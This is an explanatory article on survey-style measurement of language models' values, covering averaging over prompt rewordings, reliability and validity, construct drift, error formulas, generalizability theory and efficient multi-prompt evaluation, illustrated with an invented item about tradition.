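# Averaging over many wordings to measure the values of language models

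## Value items, rewordings and prompt ensembles

Averaging over many wordings is a method for measuring the values that a large language model expresses. People use these models as tutors, advisers and assistants, so researchers want to know which moral and political leanings the answers carry. Most researchers borrow the method of the opinion survey, giving the model a question or statement with a fixed list of answers and recording its choice.

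A model's choice of answer can depend on things that have little to do with values. It may agree with a statement in one wording and disagree with it in another, or favour whichever option comes first. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's economic score on the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, moved by 2.125 points between languages, and that the shift disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the questionnaire. One proposed remedy is to put each question to the model in dozens or hundreds of versions and pool the answers, usually by taking their mean. The pooled figure is meaningful only if the versions are still the same question in different words.

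### Putting an item to a model

A value item is one question or statement that researchers use to reveal a value. Take an invented one, "People should keep the customs their parents taught them." The attribute its writer wants to measure, called the construct, is concern for tradition. A full prompt wraps the statement in an instruction and a list of options:

> Read the statement and give the number of the answer closest to your view.
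>
> People should keep the customs their parents taught them.
>
> 1 Strongly disagree; 2 Disagree; 3 Neither agree nor disagree; 4 Agree; 5 Strongly agree

Questionnaires written for people usually need adapting before they are given to language models. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) used the World Values Survey, an international interview survey, but dropped its questions about income, health and personal experience, and replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often. Such a replacement can change the question before any paraphrases are written, since a person could easily rate religion as unimportant in her own life but important in human life.

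There are three common ways to read the answer. The first uses option probabilities. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or word piece) in its vocabulary. Researchers take the logits $l_1,\dots,l_5$ of the five option labels at the point where the answer should begin and convert them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{l_j}}$$

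If the tradition item yields probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.15, the most probable answer is "Agree" and the mean is 3.5. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this procedure for survey items and notes that public interfaces often withhold the necessary scores. The procedure is also easy to get wrong, because some models put most of their weight on the letter A with a space in front of it, which is a different token from the bare letter. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that reading the wrong set of tokens could change the top answer on more than half of the questions. It also tested scoring the complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", instead of the label alone.

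Repeated sampling needs no access to the scores. The researcher runs the same prompt $N$ times and counts how often each option comes up. A small sample often misses rarer answers. Shen and colleagues point out that five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will miss an option of 10% probability 81% of the time. Much of this error comes from the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws from them. With two options, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the 10% to about 4%. At a temperature of 1, five samples would miss the option 59% of the time.

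In the third method, the model answers in its own words, and a person or a second model then assigns the answer to one of the options. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used all three methods. It read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" where possible and drew ten samples otherwise. It also had GPT-4.1 sort open answers into five categories, with two people annotating 100 of the answers as a check. Using a model to sort answers adds another prompt, whose wording may also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judging prompts and found no feature of wording that consistently raised agreement between the scoring models.

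The methods do not always give the same answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-trained models go on to write, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were steadier when the prompt changed. The evidence on value questions is less clear. Shen and colleagues found neither method consistently steadier, and scores for the complete answer changed least. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had models predict how particular people would answer political surveys, with the options written out or lettered, and in original or reversed order. For their largest models, agreement across these layouts was 0.27 when they read the first token and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own text, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures may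 not carry over to values, because predicting other people's answers is a different task from expressing values. Still, a study that varies only the wording reads every answer the same way, so its average keeps any bias that method has.

### Changing the prompt

A variant is any version of the full prompt. The tradition item allows at least these:

| Change | What the prompt then contains |
|---|---|
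| Rewording | "It is right to carry on the customs one learned from one's parents." |
| Reversed statement | "People should feel free to drop the customs their parents taught them." |
| Changed instruction | "How far do you agree? Reply with one number and no explanation." |
| Reversed option order | The list begins with "5 Strongly agree" and ends with "1 Strongly disagree" |
| New option labels | The letters A to E replace the numbers 1 to 5 |
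| Changed framing | "Answer as an average adult American would." |

Option order and option labels are logically irrelevant. A person's view of tradition gives them no reason to answer differently when "Strongly agree" is listed first or labelled E, provided the researcher maps each answer back to its text. Yet the order of the options can also change people's answers to a survey, which Krosnick and Alwin (1987) call a response-order effect. In the table, each number moves with its text, so only the position changes. Shen and colleagues instead changed the label of "Very important" from A to D, which tests the pairing of label and text. Response-form bias is the general term for any influence of the answer format that doesn't depend on the content.

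Rewordings can be disputed, because two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing. A rewording must also still fit the answer options. "How important is it to keep one's parents' customs?" is a fair question about tradition, but "Strongly disagree" does not answer it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore showed the fixed options to the model that wrote its paraphrases and told the model to keep those options as the natural answers.

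An instruction to give one number without an explanation seems to leave the question unchanged, but other instructions may change it. One prompt in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tells the model to answer as the current AI model from its "usual stable tendencies", and to reply N/A if an item has no stable counterpart in an AI. This specifies whose view the researcher wants and adds an answer that other prompts do not offer.

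A reversed statement is harder to place. Researchers flip its score, so that a 2 counts as a 4, and use it to catch a model that agrees with everything. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, split each respondent's answers in this way. On a scale with midpoint 3, let $f$ be the mean answer to statements in the original direction and $r$ the mean answer to reversed ones, before flipping. Then

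$$\hat\theta = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f - r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(f + r) - 3$$

estimate the attitude and the response-form bias. A model that answers 4 to both tradition statements gets a neutral attitude of 3 and a bias of +1. But a person can hold, without contradiction, that people should keep the old customs and should be free to drop them. One pair of statements cannot tell such a view from plain agreeableness, so the method needs many pairs.

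The last row of the table is a different question. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) used a neutral instruction in one track of its experiment, and in another told the model to answer as an average adult American survey respondent in a given year. The second prompt calls for a prediction about Americans, so a model that doesn't value tradition could correctly answer "Agree". Such framings can be useful for other purposes. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, had models answer as a progressive activist or a social conservative to see how much the scores would change. But averaging those answers into a score for the model's own values would contaminate it.

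### From one item to 240 prompts

An item bank stores the items together with their rewordings. Suppose the bank holds 10 rewordings of the tradition item (the original counts as one), and the researcher has 4 instructions, 2 option orders and 3 sets of labels. Combining every choice with every other gives

$$10 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 = 240$$

variants of one item. Together they form its prompt ensemble, and the single value that comes out of combining the answers is the pooled score. Since every combination occurs once, each wording appears 24 times, each instruction 60 times, each label set 80 times and each option order 120 times. This is a balanced crossing, and it keeps an awkward label set from attaching itself to one wording and passing for an effect of that wording. A questionnaire of 40 such items needs 9,600 prompts, or 96,000 answers with ten samples of each. The number of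 sentences about tradition is still ten.

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) uses a design of this kind for personality questionnaires. It has five variants each of the task instruction, the item, the option symbols and the description of the character the model was to play, which makes 625 prompts for each item and character. The researchers reworded the character descriptions themselves and took the other variants from published research. They concede that nobody can exhaustively verify that the variants mean the same thing, and they treat variants as equivalent if they fall within what researchers "might realistically design". This rule is sensible for studying current practice, but prompts that meet it can still differ in meaning.

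### Reliability, validity and construct drift

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes test-retest consistency, which compares repeated administrations of a test, from parallel-forms equivalence, which compares prompts with the same meaning. For example, in ten runs of each prompt, a model might answer the original tradition prompt mostly with 4 and occasionally with 3 or 5, but answer a rewording mostly with 2. A thousand runs of each would estimate both means very precisely without reducing the gap between them.

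Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, which removes variation between runs but not between prompts. Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero and gave every item of their main personality questionnaire in a fresh context. A repeat within one long conversation is not a separate measurement, because the earlier answers have become part of the prompt.

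Validity is how far a score reflects the construct researchers say it measures. A perfectly reliable measurement can still be invalid. For example, five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every item of a 300-item personality questionnaire, including items that contradict one another. One way to check validity is to compare a model's answers with its behavior. Shen and colleagues asked models to rate actions in everyday scenarios and found that, in most cases, these ratings had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' questionnaire answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models endorse thinking before acting but often recommend impulsive actions.

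Construct drift is a change in what an item measures, caused by rewording it. "People should do as their parents taught them" shifts the tradition item towards obedience, though it looks like a fair paraphrase. "People should respect the customs their parents taught them" also drifts, since one can respect a custom without keeping it. Suppose that four of the ten rewordings have drifted to obedience, and that the model answers 4 on tradition and 2 on obedience. The pooled score is 3.2, which describes the model's answers on neither value, even though running the whole ensemble again gives the same score.

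### Two readings of a changing answer

When a model answers 4 to one variant of an item and 2 to another, one interpretation is that it has a stable disposition, which the prompts measure with noise. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos argue that ten questions about authority may get ten different answers, but that the mean and spread reveal the underlying disposition, much as psychologists infer a person's trait from many imperfect items. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) instead proposes that a model holds many perspectives at once and that each prompt brings out one of them, which would leave no single disposition to measure. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) find both assumptions, with some studies treating a model as one individual and others as a population of responses.

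Survey researchers have had the same argument about people. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recounts, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues the same people gave nearly random answers months apart, which suggested that many had no attitude to report. Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, contrasted the idea that answers reflect a true attitude plus error with the idea that people make them up on the spot. The dispute is still open. According to the trade publication PPC Land, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* finds both of the old explanations inadequate.

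Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in the questionnaires or in the language models. But their results weaken the argument that models have a stable disposition because their answers are consistent. The models looked highly consistent on questionnaires whose items nearly all point the same way, but their consistency fell to about zero when original and reversed items were evenly balanced. Much of what was stable in the models was a preference for one end of the scale. The tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, so the finding may not hold to the same degree for values.

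If the model has a single disposition and the variants err around it in all directions, adding variants brings the mean score closer to that disposition. If it has none, the mean describes the mixture of prompts, and a researcher who wrote a different mixture would get a different, equally valid number. A stable mean is not enough to distinguish these cases, because a second batch of rewordings from the same writer would probably reproduce it in both. Agreement between ensembles that different people wrote on different principles would be stronger evidence of a disposition, as would a score that predicted what the model does outside the questionnaire.

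## What an average over wordings estimates

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines the pooled score exactly. Each question in its survey describes a moral scenario and offers two possible actions, and the model chooses one. For a single prompt, the action likelihood is the total probability of all the texts the model could use to choose a given action, such as "A", "Option A" or the action repeated in full. The researchers estimated it by sampling five or ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 and sorting them into actions by fixed rules.

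The marginal action likelihood averages this quantity over a set of question forms:

$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(z)\, p(a \mid z(x))$$

Here $x$ is the scenario, $\mathcal{Z}$ is a set of question forms that should all mean the same, $z(x)$ is the scenario written in form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that form, with the weights summing to one. The result is the probability that the model chooses action $a$ when somebody picks a form at random, using those weights, and asks once. On a 5-point scale, the pooled score is the average of the mean answers to each form, using the same weights.

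Suppose a scenario asks whether to keep or drop a family custom, and three forms of the question give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for keeping it. With equal weights, the marginal action likelihood of keeping it is 0.63. A model that gave 0.63 under every form would get the same figure, so Scherrer and colleagues added measures of how the average comes about. One is entropy, which for two actions is

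$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model always chooses the same action, 1 when it splits evenly, and about 0.72 for an 80/20 split. Another is question-form consistency:

$$\text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_z \,\|\, \bar p\right)$$

In this formula $p_z$ is the model's distribution over the actions under form $z$, $\bar p$ is the equally weighted average of those distributions, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. QF-C is 1 if every form produces the same distribution. With equal weights, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

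$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} H(p_z) + (1 - \text{QF-C})$$

The entropy of the averaged answer is the sum of the model's average uncertainty within each form and the disagreement between forms. If two forms give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.47 comes from uncertainty and 0.53 from disagreement. If both forms give 0.5, the average is again 0.5 and its entropy 1 bit, but all of it comes from uncertainty. Scherrer and colleagues concede that it is hard to interpret a model that is certain under each form but inconsistent between forms, as several small models in their survey were.

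### Choosing the weights

Changing the weights changes what the average describes. If the three forms of the custom question get weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the marginal action likelihood falls from 0.63 to 0.33, and the model seems to prefer dropping the custom. Both figures are correct, but each applies to a different mix of wordings.

A natural way to weight the forms is by how often real users choose each one, but as Scherrer and colleagues note, this would require a model of how users ask. They leave the choice of weights to the analyst and warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions. In their own survey, they used three templates, each with the two actions in both orders, and weighted the six resulting forms equally.

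Equal weighting is not neutral either, because the average depends on how many near-copies of a form the set contains. Adding four slight variations of the third custom question, each with a probability of 0.2, lowers the equally weighted average to 0.39. An item bank has a similar problem when eight of ten rewordings are nearly alike. Paraphrases from a language model are also weighted in a way nobody chose, since that model produces some phrasings much more readily than others.

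What the average estimates also depends on how researchers treat refusals. Scherrer and colleagues discarded invalid answers, and when a model gave no valid answer to a form, they entered a likelihood of 0.5 for it. Under this rule, if a model always chooses the same action under three forms and always refuses under the other three, the average likelihood of that action is 0.75. Dropping the refused forms would make it 1.

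### The error of the mean

If only those six forms are of interest, the marginal action likelihood has no wording error. Its only random error comes from the limited number of answers, and with ten answers to each form the standard error is at most 0.065. There is wording error when the six forms are used to represent all the wordings someone could reasonably have used. Most claims about a model's values generalize beyond the tested prompts in this way.

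Write the answer to wording $w$ on run $r$ as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{wr} = \theta + s + d_w + e_{wr}$$

The true level $\theta$ is the position the researcher wants to know. The shared shift $s$ moves the answers to every wording by the same amount. It could come from a model's tendency to choose one end of the scale when all the rewordings point in the same direction. The wording deviation $d_w$ is specific to one wording, and it has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ across the wordings that might have been used. Run noise $e_{wr}$ changes each time the model answers and has standard deviation $\sigma_e$.

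Now average over $k$ wordings with $m$ runs each. The true level and the shift pass through unchanged, while the other two parts shrink. If the wording deviations are independent of one another, the variance of the mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}$$

If every pair of wording deviations has correlation $\rho$, the first term becomes larger:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_d^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}$$

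If the standard deviation is 0.6 across wordings and 0.4 across runs (both invented numbers), an estimate from one wording and one run has a variance of $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, or a standard deviation of 0.72. The table compares several ways of collecting more answers. Its last column adds a shared shift of 0.3 and gives the typical total error, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + \text{variance}}$.

| Design | Error SD | Total error with a shift of 0.3 |
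|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 independent wordings, 10 runs each | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 100 independent wordings, 1 run each | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 100 wordings correlated at 0.2, 1 run each | 0.28 | 0.41 |

If a repeated run takes as much compute as a new wording, adding wordings helps more, because each one reduces both variance terms. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses a rule from Miller to decide when to stop repeating runs. Repetition stops once the average variance between runs, divided by the number of runs, is far smaller than the variance between question means. For a single item, the variance between wordings would replace the variance between question means. With four runs per wording, the run part is 0.04 and the variance between wordings is 0.36, so a fifth run would add very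 little precision.

Correlation changes the picture most. A hundred wordings correlated at 0.2 reduce wording error only as much as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{100}{20.8} \approx 4.8$$

independent ones would. No number of wordings gets past the equivalent of five, and the error cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.36} \approx 0.27$. Twenty-five wordings already bring it to 0.30. Correlation of this sort is likely when one person or one language model writes all the rewordings and leans towards the same vocabulary each time. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives another reason for doubting independence, which is that one model answers all the variants of the same task.

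A researcher can't detect this problem from the answers alone. Part of each correlated deviation is common to the whole batch, so it doesn't add to the spread between wordings. In the example, the hundred answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.67, and the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.067. The true standard error is 0.28, about four times as large.

Subsampling has the same limitation. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which measures how often AI search engines mention a brand, took ten runs, drew 2,000 random subsamples of each size from one to nine, and recorded how much the subsample means varied. A researcher could do the same with the wordings of a value item to see when the pooled score stabilizes. But the means must converge as the subsamples approach the full set. At nine runs out of ten, they vary only about a third as much as the means of nine fresh runs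 would. With wordings, the subsample means would converge on the mean of that particular set, including any effect its wordings share.

Averaging does not reduce a shift shared by all the wordings, and in the table this shift accounts for most of the total error once there are a hundred independent wordings. A balanced design can cancel some shifts. For example, printing each option first equally often can cancel a constant pull towards the first option. Other shifts remain because the ensemble contains no opposite shift to cancel them.

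Errors like this also appear in studies that don't measure values. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 test questions and gave them to 34 models. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but their accuracy fell significantly. A hundred more paraphrases from GPT-4o mini would presumably have confirmed the lower scores, but they wouldn't have shown whether the paraphrases were harder or the original wordings were too familiar to the models. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the measured error. The models shared much of the error, and their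 combined ratings matched the pupils' learning less well.

### The mean and its alternatives

The error formula assumes that the answers scatter around one level. Suppose instead that the model answers 1 to half the variants of an item and 5 to the other half. The pooled score is 3, which would ordinarily mean that the model neither agrees nor disagrees, but the model never gives that answer. The table compares this case with three other invented ensembles of 100 variants.

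| Answers | Mean | Median | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 answer 1, 50 answer 5 | 3.00 | anything from 1 to 5 | none |
| 51 answer 1, 49 answer 5 | 2.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 answer 4, 40 answer 2 | 3.20 | 4 | 4 |

In the third ensemble, the median (the middle answer after sorting) avoids the misleading neutrality of the mean, but it is unstable. If two variants switch from 1 to 5, the median also moves from 1 to 5, while the mean moves only from 2.96 to 3.04. The majority answer is just as unstable when the answers are split almost evenly.

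The last row is the drifting tradition item from the previous section, scaled up to 100 variants. Its median and majority are both 4, the model's answer on tradition, so they are more accurate than the mean here, but only because the drifted rewordings are in the minority. If 60 of the 100 had drifted towards obedience, both would be 2, and the summary would describe the wrong construct with no sign of the error.

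Reporting the full distribution of answers shows the split that the mean hides. Researchers should report it separately for each wording, because the pooled distribution doesn't show whether wording affects the answers. Suppose one model answers 1 or 5 with equal probability to every wording, and another always answers 1 to half the wordings and 5 to the rest. Their pooled distributions are the same, but wording affects only the second model's answers.

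In tests of ability, a model can have a good average even though its answers change from one wording to the next. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions together with paraphrases, always taking the most probable output. They compared several kinds of accuracy. Expected accuracy averages over the wordings of each question and then over the questions. Majority-vote accuracy scores the most frequent answer. Strict accuracy counts a question only if the model gets every wording right, and a more generous measure counts it if the model gets at least one right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 52.3% with the original wordings and 52.7% by majority vote. These totals were close because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but the majority verdict differed from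 the original one on 16.5% of the questions, and the paraphrases produced conflicting verdicts on 31%.

A researcher could report the share of items on which a model agrees under every wording. This strict measure is useful for finding commitments that survive rewording, but it depends heavily on the number of wordings. A model that agrees with each wording independently with probability 0.95 agrees with all ten wordings of an item about 60% of the time, but with all of a hundred only about 0.6% of the time. Strict scores are therefore not comparable between studies that use different numbers of wordings, whereas the expected value of the mean does not depend on that number.

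Another option is to accept an answer only when most of the variants agree on it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared such rules for models that grade texts, using five judging prompts and three datasets with human ratings. Requiring more than half of the prompts to agree gave correlations with the human ratings of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, against 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for the plain average. These figures overstate the case for voting because the rule discards every case without a consensus, which was 41% of cases on tasks with more than two possible scores. Keeping those cases and scoring them by the average gave correlations of 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so the plain average did better on two of the three datasets. In a values study, the same rule would remove the items whose answers depend on wording and make the model's values look more settled than they are.

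The mean is still the natural summary when the answers cluster around one level, and its error is the easiest to calculate. Reporting the spread between wordings beside it takes no extra effort and would distinguish the first two ensembles in the table.

### Why more wordings do not replace more items

A questionnaire adds a source of error that a single item doesn't have, because its items are only a few of the many that could have represented the construct. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance of scores by source.

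In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores should tell apart, which for a values questionnaire is usually the models. The facets are the conditions that vary between measurements, such as items, wordings and runs. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes. A decision study uses those estimates to project how reliable a different design would be, such as one with twice as many items.

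For models $m$, items $i$, wordings $w$ that each belong to one item, and one run per prompt, the variance that disturbs comparisons between models is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_w}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of items and $n_w$ the number of wordings per item. The term $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measures how far the differences between models depend on the item. One model may be more traditional than another about family customs and less traditional about religion. The term $\sigma_{mw}^2$ does the same for wordings of one item, and $\sigma_e^2$ is run noise. The generalizability coefficient

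$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

is the share of the variance in the final scores that reflects lasting differences between models. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for 0.80.

Suppose that $\sigma_m^2$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is 0.40. Keep the wording and run variances of the earlier example, 0.36 and 0.16, and assume that the wording deviations are independent and specific to each model. The projections are then:

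| Items | Wordings per item | Prompts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.98 |

With five items, even infinitely many wordings would not raise the coefficient above 0.56, because $\sigma_{mi}^2/n_i$ does not contain $n_w$. Fifty items in a single wording do much better with a tenth of the prompts. A hundred versions of a statement about parental customs measure the model's attitude to parental customs precisely, but give no information about religion or ceremony, which are also part of tradition. Adding items reduces all three terms, but it helps only if the new items measure the same construct.

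*Measure what Matters* (2025) suggests how much items can affect responses. In its situational judgment tests, models play characters and respond to short scenarios. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance in the responses and the character for less than 4%. The analysis did not isolate the interaction between character and scenario, which is the part of the variance that would distort a comparison of characters.

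Adding items has limits too. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks in which one language model grades the answers of others, using 350,000 judgments. If a single judge grades everything, its particular leanings towards some systems affect every question, and more questions don't dilute them. As the number of questions grows, the coefficient approaches a ceiling of

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

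where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between the graded systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance from the interaction of system and judge. For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the ceiling was 0.60 when Anand counted nine judges as the possible graders and 0.80 when the set contained only the six current ones. The reliability of the benchmark therefore depends on which judges a researcher regards as interchangeable, much as the marginal action likelihood depends on the weights of the question forms.

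In a values questionnaire, an instruction that accompanies every item plays the same role as the single judge. If the instruction affects models differently, the resulting variance $\sigma_{mt}^2$ is divided only by the number of instructions. Adding even a small value of 0.025 to the example above would cap the coefficient at 0.80 for a study with one instruction, no matter how many items and rewordings it used.

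*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) comes closest to applying the theory to values. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or loss of memory between conversations. The study used five instruments, including forced choices, a direct request for an exchange rate and a prediction of the model's own choice, and repeated everything five times. Three models gave too few usable answers, which left five for the main analysis. The model's ranking of the outcomes had a generalizability coefficient of 0.348 across the five instruments. Hung projects that a single instrument would reach only about 0.10 and that about 38 would be needed to reach 0.80. These instruments differ much more than paraphrases do, so a value item could need far fewer rewordings. The result still suggests that a score averaged over many wordings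 of one instrument may be a poor guide to the results from another instrument.

Projections of this kind are only as reliable as their variance estimates, and a handful of models gives a poor estimate of the variance between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on safety benchmarks and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It projected 0.51 for a larger design with 12 benchmarks, but the data are consistent with scores that are useless and with scores that are very reliable. The design must also make it possible to estimate each source of variance separately. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits brand recommendations, gives a projection formula with separate terms for repeated runs and for models, but its reported estimates come from a simpler fit in which the pairing of model and prompt is the only source of variance besides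 residual noise.

The coefficient above applies to comparisons between models. A claim about one model's position on the scale, such as that it leans towards tradition, is also affected by anything that shifts all the models together. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the corresponding formula, which adds these shared effects to the error and yields a second coefficient, $\Phi$, that is never higher than the first. For example, when Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased benchmarks, the models' ranking was stable but their scores were not.

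Neither coefficient detects a bias that is constant within each model but differs between models. For example, if agreeing moves the score in the same direction on every item, differences in how readily models agree become part of $\sigma_m^2$ and raise the coefficients.

### Spending a limited number of prompts

Running every combination of wording, instruction and item soon takes a large number of model runs, so researchers have developed ways to run only some of the combinations. They tested the methods described here on ability questions and on models acting as judges, so the same reduction in runs may not be possible for items about values.

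PromptEval, the best-developed of these methods, estimates how a model would perform under each of a large set of prompt templates. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, start from a grid with a row for every template and a column for every question, and fill it in as follows:

1. Choose a small number of cells. The procedure repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest trials so far and pairs it with an untried question that also has few trials. This keeps the sample balanced in both directions.
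2. Run those prompts and record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.
3. Fit a model in which the probability of a correct answer depends on how helpful the template is, $\theta_i$, and how hard the question is, $\beta_j$:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

4. Estimate each template's score by combining its observed answers with predictions for the questions it did not receive. If a template got 14 of 20 questions right and the model predicts an average of 0.6 on the other 80, its estimated score is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.62$.
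5. Sort the estimated scores to obtain their distribution, and read off the median or any other quantile.

The equation in the third step is the Rasch model from educational testing. Some versions of PromptEval also predict $\theta_i$ from the text of the template, so that the estimate for a template with few trials can use results from similar templates. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the method estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as many trials as it takes to run two templates in full. It was most accurate for the middle of the distribution and required more trials for the extremes, such as the score that only 5% of templates fall below.

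A researcher who wants only the mean doesn't need the fitted model, because the average of a balanced random sample of cells estimates the average of the whole grid. Estimating the distribution across templates does require the model, because with a few trials per template, the raw scores differ partly by chance and make the templates look more variable than they are.

Applying PromptEval to value items raises two difficulties. First, the method assumes that a template helps or hinders in a similar way across all questions. Instructions and option orders might behave like this, since they accompany every item, but a rewording belongs to one item, so there are no results on other items from which to estimate its effect. Second, the fitted model predicts untested cells from the general pattern. If an instruction changed the meaning of only one item, the prediction for that cell would look normal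 unless the cell was in the sample. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open the separate problem of how to choose the templates.

Adaptive methods decide case by case whether to run more prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* trained a classifier to predict whether the first judging prompt would agree with the majority of five, and ran the other four only when it predicted disagreement. The paper reported that this reduced the calls per case from five to about two and recovered 86% of the decisions that all five prompts would have produced. The reduction is probably smaller for tasks with more than two possible scores. The calculation applies the classifier's 69% success rate on stable cases to all cases, but the first prompt matched the majority in only 44% of cases. Using the classifier's error rates for both stable and unstable cases gives about three calls.

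Stopping early creates a further problem for value items. A classifier trained on majorities learns which items tend to get a typical first answer. If it predicts that an item is stable, that item would be measured with a single wording and its score would include that wording's full deviation. The classifier could reduce the number of calls in a pilot study, but the final scores would mix items averaged over many wordings with items that had only one.

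## Writing rewordings and checking the text for changes of meaning

The error formula for a pooled score assumes that every wording is a version of the same question. The formula doesn't test this assumption, so researchers have to make sure it is true when they write and check the rewordings. To produce rewordings, they usually ask a language model for paraphrases, replace words with synonyms, restructure the sentence, or translate it into another language and back. The examples below start from the tradition item, "People should keep the customs their parents taught them."

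### Four ways to produce rewordings

Having a model write the rewordings takes the least work. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning, avoid negations, keep questions as questions and complete sentence fragments naturally. The rule against negations stops the model from reversing a statement by adding "not", but it can also cause errors because some value items need a negation. "It is not wrong to drop the customs one's parents taught" means only that people may drop them. A model that avoids the negation might change "not wrong" to "right", which recommends dropping them.

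Survey questions written as sentence fragments are risky to paraphrase because some make sense only with their answer options. In an example from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, GPT-5.6 Sol paraphrased an incomplete question without seeing the options. Its five versions changed the question's meaning, so the original options no longer answered them. When the researchers also showed it the options, all five new versions kept the intended meaning.

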